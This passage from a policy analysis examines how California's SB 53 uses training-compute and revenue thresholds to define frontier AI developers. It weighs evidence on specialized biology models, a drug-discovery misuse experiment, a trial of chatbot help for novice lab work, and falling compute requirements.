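Four invented models illustrate the effect of each version. The first is a protein model trained with 6 × 10^23 operations by a biotechnology company. The second is a compact chatbot trained with 2 × 10^24 operations by a large laboratory that has also trained a model above 10^26. The third is a general model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by a start-up with $20 million in revenue, and the fourth is the same model from a firm with $5 billion in revenue.

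| Model | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 8 | SB 53, July 17 | SB 53 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compact chatbot from a large laboratory | Not covered | Covered, unless the laboratory explains why it is excluded | The same, if the laboratory's revenue exceeds $100 million | Not covered; incident reports voluntary |
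| 2 × 10^26 model from a start-up | Covered if its compute costs over $100 million | Full duties | Not covered | Basic duties |
| 2 × 10^26 model from a large firm | Covered if its compute costs over $100 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The "full duties" of SB 53 were much lighter than those of SB 1047, which could have stopped a developer from releasing a model. The table compares who is covered, but the burden of being covered differs between columns.

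SB 1047 treated the start-up and the large firm alike because it valued their compute at average market prices. By Heim and Koessler's figures, 2 × 10^26 operations cost about $140 million in 2024. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, that cost falls to $100 million after about a year, and the bill would no longer have covered either model. With the less efficient chips in the earlier worked example, the run costs about $278 million and stays covered for roughly three years. SB 53 has no cost condition, so cheaper chips do not remove models from its coverage. More companies will cross its compute threshold each year, but the revenue tier limits what most of the new ones have to do.

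The start-up's duties changed with every version, from the full set to none and then to publishing a short list of facts about the model, although the model stayed the same. If someone stole the model's weights or used it to plan an attack, the harm would not depend on the start-up's revenue. The start-up's public report would list the supported languages, while the large firm's report on an identical model would have to summarize the firm's findings on catastrophic risk. Lawmakers can defend this difference as matching duties to resources, but not as a measure of risk. If the large firm bought the start-up, the two would become affiliates, the buyer's revenue would count, and the start-up would have the same duties as the large firm.

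Whether the chatbot counts as a frontier model depends partly on how the laboratory made it, so two chatbots of the same size and ability could be classified differently. If the laboratory trained it from scratch, or on text that a larger model had written, then on the most natural reading only its own training counts, since the act does not mention distillation. If the laboratory instead cut parameters out of a frontier model and retrained what was left, that looks like a material modification of an existing model, so the original training run would count and the chatbot would be a frontier model.

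Only the July texts covered a chatbot trained from scratch. The September amendments, which the committee attributed to opposition concerns, ended that coverage. Only the enacted law gives the start-up some duties but not all of them. No version covered the protein model, the clearest example of what Newsom's veto message had described, so the industry groups that quoted the message in July were right that SB 53 left it out.

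### Who may change the definitions

Both of the committee's analyses quote the expert group's advice that lawmakers should be able to update the numbers and also "to change the metrics altogether". The July version of the bill followed this advice more closely than the final version.

The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adopt regulations redefining "large developer" by January 1, 2027, and yearly after that. If he had done nothing, the original definition would have stayed in force. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that he could have set a new compute threshold or used model capabilities or financial resources instead. The only firm limit was that the definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier".

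CalChamber and its allies objected that no Attorney General should have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law. They also pointed out that the draft permitted regulations but did not require them, so he could have chosen to review the evidence every five years. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might do more to keep the definition current. The September version came close to this suggestion by making the review compulsory and annual and returning the power to act on it to the Legislature. The committee listed the change among its concessions to opponents but did not say that the letter caused it.

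| Law or draft | Who can change coverage | What they can change | Could a compact model from a small company be added? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | The two compute figures | No, because the $100 million cost condition would remain |
| SB 53, July | Attorney General, by regulation | The whole definition of a large developer | No, but he would have to send the Legislature a proposal if such developers became dangerous |
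| SB 53 as enacted | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Anything, by passing another law | Only by a new law, and no agency has a specific duty to propose one |
| EU AI Act | The regulator, for individual models | Which models below 10^25 operations count as posing systemic risk | Yes, on evidence such as test results or number of users |

The EU's regulator can cover a single small model without changing the general rule. California's Attorney General would have had to write a definition that fitted the model and others like it, and could not have included a small company's model. The European approach gives developers less certainty in advance.

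California's Department of Technology must submit its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that they might go beyond compute and revenue to criteria based on capability. The act, however, requires the Department to advise on how to keep "frontier model" applying to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and "large frontier developer" applying to well-resourced developers.

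The act asks the Department for advice on three definitions, though a press release from Newsom's office described the review more broadly, as yearly recommendations for "appropriate updates to the law". A compact chatbot that matched the largest models could arguably be at the frontier, so the Department could recommend a definition that included it. A narrow biology model would be much harder to include, because the Department's instructions start from foundation models.

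The Department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the Department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the act's purposes allow. A federal threshold higher than California's could therefore lead the Department to recommend covering fewer models.

The advice has no effect until the Legislature passes a bill, and SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest runs grow nearly threefold in that time. Legislators can also ignore the advice, and they could have amended the law without it. The review does give them a public report each year that they would otherwise have to commission, and it gives critics an occasion to ask why they have not acted.

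The Legislature had a reason to keep the decision, since moving a threshold changes who must obey the law, and an elected body is easier to hold to account for that than an official acting alone. The July draft had reserved only the decision to extend the law to small companies for legislators. The final act reserved all the decisions for them, including the technical adjustments that the expert group most wanted a quick way to make.

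### Newsom's signing message

On September 29, 2025, Newsom approved SB 53 and gave the Senate his reasons in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025). He wrote that the experts' report had provided "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and that SB 53 built on it. He did not mention compute, the 10^26 threshold, the revenue tier or smaller models. Most of the message concerns California's leadership and its relationship with the federal government. He asked the Legislature to watch for national standards and, if they came, to align the state's law with them without lowering its protections.

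Newsom did not explain in his signing message why he accepted a threshold he had criticized a year earlier. Signing messages are often short and do not defend every clause, but coverage had been the main subject of his veto. His most likely explanation would have been that the experts he appointed had accepted compute as a possible first filter, and that duties to publish information do less damage than SB 1047's duties when the filter catches a harmless model. That would have answered his complaint about the burden on large systems but not the one about small models.

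Newsom had more influence over SB 53 than he had chosen to use on SB 1047. In the governor's press release, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", whereas in 2024 Wiener had said that the governor's office did not engage while SB 1047 was moving through the legislature. The release does not list the changes that the governor's office requested. If it asked for the bill to cover smaller models, it did not get that change.

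Newsom's veto message had warned of a false sense of security. SB 53 does better on this point because the Legislature stated plainly in finding (n) what the law leaves out, at least for general models. Newsom did not repeat the warning when he signed SB 53. He wrote that Californians could have greater confidence that "frontier AI models are responsibly developed and deployed", a claim about the models the law covers.

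## Whether small specialized models can be as dangerous as large general ones

A company that builds a model for designing proteins or drugs has no duties under SB 53, because the law covers only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Newsom warned in his veto letter that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and narrow scientific models are the most natural example. They are clearly small, but it is harder to show that they are dangerous, because most of the evidence concerns what they can design on a computer, and making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and skill.

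### How far biology models fall below the threshold

A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, and DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units. A developer can treat each unit as a token and train a model to predict the missing ones, much as a chatbot learns from text. The trained model can estimate whether a mutation will do damage and propose sequences that do not exist in nature.

xTrimoPGLM, the protein model that crossed the Biden order's biological threshold, comes from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. At about 6 × 10^23 operations it is roughly the scale of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released three years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Biohub's *ESM3*, the announcement of a later protein model, gives a figure of more than 10^24, which its developers believed was the most compute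 anyone had applied to a biological model.

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in Palo Alto, California, is larger still. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that it has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9.3 × 10^12, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Evo 2's design differs from that of standard language models, so the true figure may be somewhat different.

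| Model | Learns from | Parameters | Training compute | Share of 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xTrimoPGLM | Proteins | 100 billion | About 6 × 10^23 | 0.6 percent |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 98 billion | Over 10^24 | About 1 percent |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 40 billion | About 2.2 × 10^24 (estimate) | About 2 percent |

Most biology models are far smaller than these. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, found training runs as small as 10^17 operations. It estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs in the high millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler's 2024 price implies about $700,000, but either cost would have been well below SB 1047's $100 million condition.

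Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the leading protein and DNA language models has been growing about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Evo 2 would cross 10^26 operations after about three years. Epoch's range for the growth rate is 2.0-fold to 6.0-fold a year, so the wait could be as short as two years or longer than five. Models that predict one property, such as a protein's shape, use about a tenth as much compute, and that amount has been growing more slowly.

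Developers of these models also document fewer precautions than chatbot developers do. In Epoch AI's database, 95 percent of the leading general language models have some documented safeguard, compared with 1.4 percent of the other models. Developers reported testing for dangerous abilities before release for only 2.3 percent of all the models.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Many of the models have no plausible use in a weapon, so their developers had little reason to add safeguards. Epoch AI also used a language model to extract most of the entries from published papers. Its staff checked every entry that recorded a safeguard but did not check most of the entries that recorded none.

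Universities built most of these models, and many are open to anyone. The Arc Institute's post *Evo 2*, about the model's first year, reports more than 88,000 downloads from GitHub and over 100,000 from Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. A new law could impose duties on the developer of such a model but could not recall copies already downloaded.

### The drug-discovery experiment

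The best-known demonstration that a small scientific model can be misused comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs for rare and neglected diseases. After the company was invited in 2020 to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, two of its scientists, Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina, wondered whether their drug-design program would produce poisons as readily as medicines.

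According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a company's AI drug discovery program, run overnight on a 2015 Mac, proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the company's scoring method predicted would be more toxic than VX.

If the computer had performed a trillion operations per second for six hours, the total would have been about 2 × 10^16, less than a billionth of SB 53's threshold. Those operations ran the program rather than trained it, so a legal count of training compute would exclude them, but they give a sense of how little computing the task took.

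The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited this experiment in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, in a passage headed "Risks of frontier models". The experiment is a poor example of those risks, because the same analysis describes frontier models as the most advanced models trained on a wide range of knowledge, and the experiment used a drug-design program that runs on an old Mac. Neither SB 1047 nor any version of SB 53 would have covered that program, but a legislator who read the passage could easily have thought that SB 53 dealt with this danger.

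The toxicity figures were predictions, and the scientists made and tested none of the molecules, so the experiment did not show that anyone could make a weapon this way. They also chose not to narrow the list by computer, because they worried that they had already crossed an ethical line. Some of the 40,000 may be harmless or impossible to make. The committee accurately called them "potential" chemical warfare agents but did not mention that nobody had tested them.

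The experiment also did not measure how much the software would add to what an attacker could already do. VX and the other known weapons were already in the scientific literature. Finding them on the list suggests that the program can identify molecules that really are toxic, but it gives an attacker nothing new. The new molecules might, but only if the predictions are right. The people who ran the software were also professionals using their own company's product.

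Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology would readily help to build a weapon. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

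Both can be right. The experiment is good evidence that a count of operations is not enough to tell whether a model can propose poisons, which is enough to establish the gap Newsom described. But it is weak evidence of how much harm would result from that gap.

### Experts, novices and the laboratory

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point applies to biology too, and it supports the main argument for concentrating on large general models. A protein model returns a sequence, but the user has to know what to ask for, judge whether the answer makes sense, and make the protein in a laboratory. Anyone who can do all that is already an expert, and few experts want to cause a massacre. A chatbot can answer people who don't know what to ask and explain each step in plain language. On this argument, general models are more dangerous because they could make many more people capable of an attack.

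In support, the committee's analysis cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students explored whether chatbots could help people without special training create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had identified four such pathogens and supplied written guidance. Nobody tried to follow the guidance, so the exercise showed that chatbots could produce plausible text, but not whether a novice could use it.

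Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

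Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone and had to find their own instructions. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was success in the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots managed it (5.2 percent), and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The chatbot group did better on some other measures:

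- Its success rate was higher in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, at 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, which just missed statistical significance.
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells was significant, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent.
- A larger share of the group reached each stage of the work, at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

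Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean chatbots had no effect, and lower values, which would mean they reduced the chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

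The planned comparison is not very informative either. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Doubling the odds would raise a success rate of 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, or nine or ten people instead of five.

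The study shows that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, and it makes a very large average effect unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The result doesn't carry over well to newer models or more practiced users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, and note that biology-specific systems released since then make fewer of the errors that hindered their participants. The trial gave people a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker could work for much longer than 156 hours.

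The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it, and they registered their main measure in advance. The industry money is therefore not a strong reason to doubt the findings.

The trial cannot show whether small specialized models are more or less dangerous than large general ones, because no group used a protein or DNA design model. The results weaken the claim that general models had already made novices dangerous by 2025. They also support the view that laboratory work is the main obstacle, since more than 93 percent of each group failed at the core tasks. Laboratory work would be just as much of an obstacle for a novice using a protein model.

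It would offer much less protection against trained biologists, the people for whom specialized tools are made. The evidence is thinnest here, because few developers of such tools have tested them for dangerous abilities. An expert team trying to design something new might well gain more from a specialized model than from a chatbot, but neither the trial nor the drug-discovery experiment measured that.

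### When a general model runs a specialized one

The argument that specialized tools need expert users is also getting weaker. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have made computational biology more accessible. A researcher can state a goal in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, runs the design tool and fixes the errors. The user still needs a laboratory, but operating the software takes less skill.

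When an agent running on a general model uses a specialized one, the danger comes from both models, but SB 53 covers only the general model's developer, and only if that model is above 10^26 operations. According to the committee's summary of the bill, "catastrophic risk" also excludes cases where other software was involved and the frontier model made no material contribution. An agent that only starts a design program might fall within the exclusion, while an agent that chose the target and corrected the user's mistakes probably would not. Many real cases would fall somewhere in between.

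The large developers' safeguards therefore give some indirect protection against misuse of biological tools that have none. NTI reports that some companies limit public access to agents that use these tools, and its interviews suggest that the safeguards often hinder legitimate research. But a skilled user can run an openly available tool without an agent.

### A separate threshold for biology

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The order's general threshold would not have covered these narrow models for years.

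The order required companies above either threshold to tell the federal government about their plans, their protections against theft and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behavior out of a model. Heim and Koessler thought this was a proper use of a compute threshold because reporting puts relatively little burden on harmless developers. The order also required the Commerce Department to update the technical definitions regularly.

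However, 10^23 operations is a low threshold. Reaching it would cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price and less than $1 million even at Epoch AI's higher figure for biology runs, which a well-funded university group could afford. In early 2024, Epoch AI knew of one biological sequence model above the threshold and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it. At the growth rate Epoch AI later estimated, the training compute of leading models increases tenfold in less than two years.

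The evidence is mixed on how closely compute tracks danger. Heim and Koessler were most doubtful about a biological threshold for highly specialized tools, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. They thought data quality mattered much more for these tools than for general models. But they thought a threshold could make sense for language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3.

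Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that protein language models had benefited greatly from more compute. In its later survey, it concluded that compute was not the main bottleneck for biological models in general and might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. Progress seemed to depend more on the availability and quality of data.

Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of Evo 2's training data. The model predicted the sequences of such viruses poorly, and its scores were unrelated to how well proteins from human viruses work. By the rule of thumb, training Evo 2 took more than twenty times the order's threshold, yet it lacked the ability that would worry a regulator most, which a much smaller model trained on different data might have.

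The words "primarily biological" also left out general scientific models that were trained only partly on biological databases. Epoch AI gave the example of Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for scientific text that took more than 10^23 operations to train.

The same could be true of a much larger model. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences. If these average 200 tokens each, they total 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14 percent of the ten trillion typically used to train a model with 10^25 operations. A developer could include all of these sequences in such a model's training data and still be below both thresholds.

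Compute thresholds are also hard to apply to modified models. About one in five models in Epoch AI's newer database is a modified version of an earlier one, and modification usually takes little compute. A rule that counted only the additional compute would miss nearly all of these models, while one that also counted the original training would put a university group over the threshold for making a small change to someone else's model.

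The order's biological threshold would also have missed the drug-discovery program, because the program designed small molecules and was not trained mainly on biological sequences. A similar threshold for chemistry would have to be so low that it covered models trained on ordinary laptops.

To cover narrow scientific models, California would have needed a separate category alongside SB 53's foundation models, and probably a different trigger.

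### Controls on data, access and DNA orders

If data matter more than compute, a law could regulate the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a proposal from February 2026, recommends listing the types of biological data most likely to enable misuse and giving only those types legal and technical protections. At present each developer decides alone what to leave out of its training data. The argument for the change is that AI is becoming easier to obtain, while biological data are still expensive and require expertise to produce.

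The restrictions could be narrow. Epoch AI found that about 97 percent of the entries in UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, came from cellular organisms and 2 percent from viruses, only some of which cause disease. Most biologists would never need a restricted dataset. Those who did would face extra work, and data security rules have been cumbersome in the past, according to the proposal itself.

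A data trigger does fairly well on the three practical tests that Newsom's expert group used to compare triggers. A developer knows before training which data it will use. Whether people could agree on the measure would depend on the quality of the list. Outsiders would have difficulty checking it because developers often keep their training data private, although the proposal's data-tracking tools might help.

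The greatest weakness of data controls is that they cannot recover data that is already public. They also give little protection if someone can put the missing knowledge back into an open model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports research showing that filtering the training data is not enough by itself to prevent this. Data controls would therefore do the most good for datasets that nobody has yet released.

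The review describes another checkpoint, between the computer and the laboratory. A designer who wants physical DNA often has to order it, and the manufacturer can screen the requested sequence first. This check applies to every customer, whether the design came from a chatbot, a protein model or a textbook, so nobody has to measure the model. It works only if suppliers take part and their screening keeps up with new designs. The paper on the MIT classroom exercise also recommended strict screening of DNA orders. The Assembly committee recorded that advice in a footnote to its analysis of SB 53, but the provisions it lists for the bill include no such requirement.

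DNA screening does nothing about chemical weapons. For drug-design software, Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors proposed waiting lists that require users to prove their credentials, and systems that let people request results without obtaining the model. A developer can restrict access this way only while it keeps the model on its own computers. In Epoch AI's survey of biology models, just 3.8 percent were available only on those terms.

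## Whether training compute still separates the most capable models from the rest

Newsom's remark about smaller models also applies to compact chatbots. A compact chatbot that is as capable as a large model raises the same worry that it could help novices with weapons. The number of such models that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses depends on how closely capability still follows training compute.

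Training compute separates the most capable models from the rest less reliably than it used to. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, and OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, its best model in August 2025, with less compute than the threshold. The most advanced abilities still seem to appear first at the companies with the most computing power, but not always in their largest models.

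### Four ways to gain ability without more training compute

Developers keep finding better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes small experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute for the same result in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. Some improvements therefore help large developers most. SB 53's threshold is based only on the number of operations, so a developer that learns to do the same work with a tenth of the operations has only a tenth as many counted toward the threshold.

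Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's answers, using AIME and MATH for competition mathematics and GPQA for graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
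| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation takes very little compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens can be enough. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. The model's original training took far more, but almost certainly far less than the threshold.

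Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold, if the smaller model has to keep a broad range of abilities. The savings can be much larger if it needs only one narrow ability. This is a problem for a law about weapons and cyberattacks, because an attacker may need only one such ability.

SB 53 most naturally reads as counting only the compute used to train the distilled model itself. Arnold and Bernardo suggested that paperwork duties could apply to only one of several similar models, while rules meant to prevent a particular harm may have to cover distilled copies. SB 53 consists mostly of paperwork, so leaving out a company's distilled models matters little if the company has already reported on the original. It matters more when a rival makes the copy, because the rival may have filed nothing.

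A developer can make synthetic data by having a large model rewrite messy web pages or produce worked problems, then train a small model on the result. Epoch AI suspects that most recent gains in efficiency came from better data, including synthetic data, rather than from better algorithms. SB 53 does not mention the operations another model uses to write the data, so they probably do not count toward its compute threshold. Researchers have not settled what to count either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data.

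Models can also do more computation when people use them. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. SB 53's compute threshold includes the computation used for this training, but not the computation the models use to reason through their answers.

Counting the compute a model uses to reason through its answers toward the 10^26 threshold would not fix the rule. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^15. Reaching 10^26 would take fifty billion such answers. The count would mostly measure how popular a model was, and the developer could not know it before release.

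### How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Until recently, the usual estimate was that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources for it. Epoch AI found that the requirement halves about every eight months, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at a fourfold yearly gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributed around threefold of that to better algorithms. It measured the cost of running models rather than training them, so it is only an indirect check.

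Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each AI model one number for ability and each benchmark one for difficulty, and predicts the score from the gap between them. They then related ability to compute:

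ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at four sizes. Among models at the frontier, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

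The uncertainty is very large. The first two Llama generations give yearly savings of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues distrust but cannot explain. Their full range runs from 1, which means no saving, to 50. They also assume that the saving is the same for small and large runs, which the Transformer experiments make doubtful. They left out distilled models because distillation uses compute that isn't counted in the student's own total. That makes sense for measuring algorithmic progress, but distilled models are among those a compute threshold is most likely to miss.

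*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how soon anyone could reach an existing level of AI ability with less compute, which is closer to a legislator's question. It comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several score levels on a public index, the team found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them over time. Any technique counts, including distillation and reasoning.

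The weighted average across the levels was about sixtyfold a year, and the median was sixteenfold. Individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which reflects how few models each line is based on. Overall, the team expected twentyfold for the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that its estimate overstates the gain, because developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and because reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored about 41 on the index when it answered directly and about 50 when it reasoned first, with the same training. The critic also suspected that a couple of inefficient large models accounted for the result. Removing them lowered the average to 44-fold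 and left the median at sixteenfold. The critic still agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

After weighing most of these estimates, Epoch AI put the figure at roughly tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and warned that its estimate might change from day to day. A severalfold yearly saving seems well supported, but the exact multiple is unknown.

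### A dated example

Suppose a dangerous ability first appeared on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, in a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until 10^25 operations are enough is:

t = log(10) ÷ log(r)

With r = 3, t is 2.1 years, and with r = 6 it is just under 1.3 years. The table also includes MIRI's twentyfold estimate and the dates when 10^24 would be enough.

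| Yearly saving | Time until 10^25 is enough | Date | Date when 10^24 is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | 25 months | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Sixfold | 15 months | January 2027 | April 2028 |
| Twentyfold | 9 months | July 2026 | April 2027 |

At the sixfold rate, developers could reproduce the ability with a tenth of the compute at about the time the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and falling chip prices would lower that cost. A developer could then build the model with compute well below California's threshold, and a run just under 10^25 would also fall below the EU's default threshold.

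To keep covering models with that one ability, the Legislature would have to cut the threshold to a third or a sixth of its value every year. Each cut would also bring in many models without it.

### The best model was not the largest

Unlike earlier generations, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the model before it, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how OpenAI divided compute between pretraining and the later stages of training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on the later stages. The methods behind reasoning models then made the later stages much more productive, so a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

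In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. Epoch AI stresses that this tenfold reduction in pretraining is a rough figure. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken time and experiments it could not spare while competitors were gaining ground.

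The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score using the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI publishes the index alongside estimates of training compute, when it has them.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Index score (interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 (122–134) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 (140–148) |
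| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147 (144–154) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150 (146–158) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 (143–152) |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 (145–155) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No estimate | 158 (155–166) |

Grok 4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, though the intervals overlap. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about a tenth of the compute.

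If the speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 used only two-thirds of the compute needed to reach California's threshold. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 also fell short. According to Epoch AI, they used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6.3 × 10^25 operations. The compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster, but those runs often did not produce the best model. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

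SB 53 would still have covered OpenAI as a company. Epoch AI puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below Grok 4's, so GPT-4.5 was probably above the law's compute threshold. But the enacted law requires a public report only for a new frontier model, and on this estimate GPT-5 would not have been one. The July 8 draft would have required a report on GPT-5, but the Legislature dropped that requirement about a month after OpenAI released the model.

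### How far behind open models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly indicates how long a threshold usefully covers a new ability. Many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that those released around the end of 2025 used about 5 × 10^24 operations in training, a twentieth of California's threshold.

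In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by test, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a benchmark of reasoning about furniture assembly.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests, the latter of which developers cannot train for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch AI's index, the real lag would be closer to eight months.

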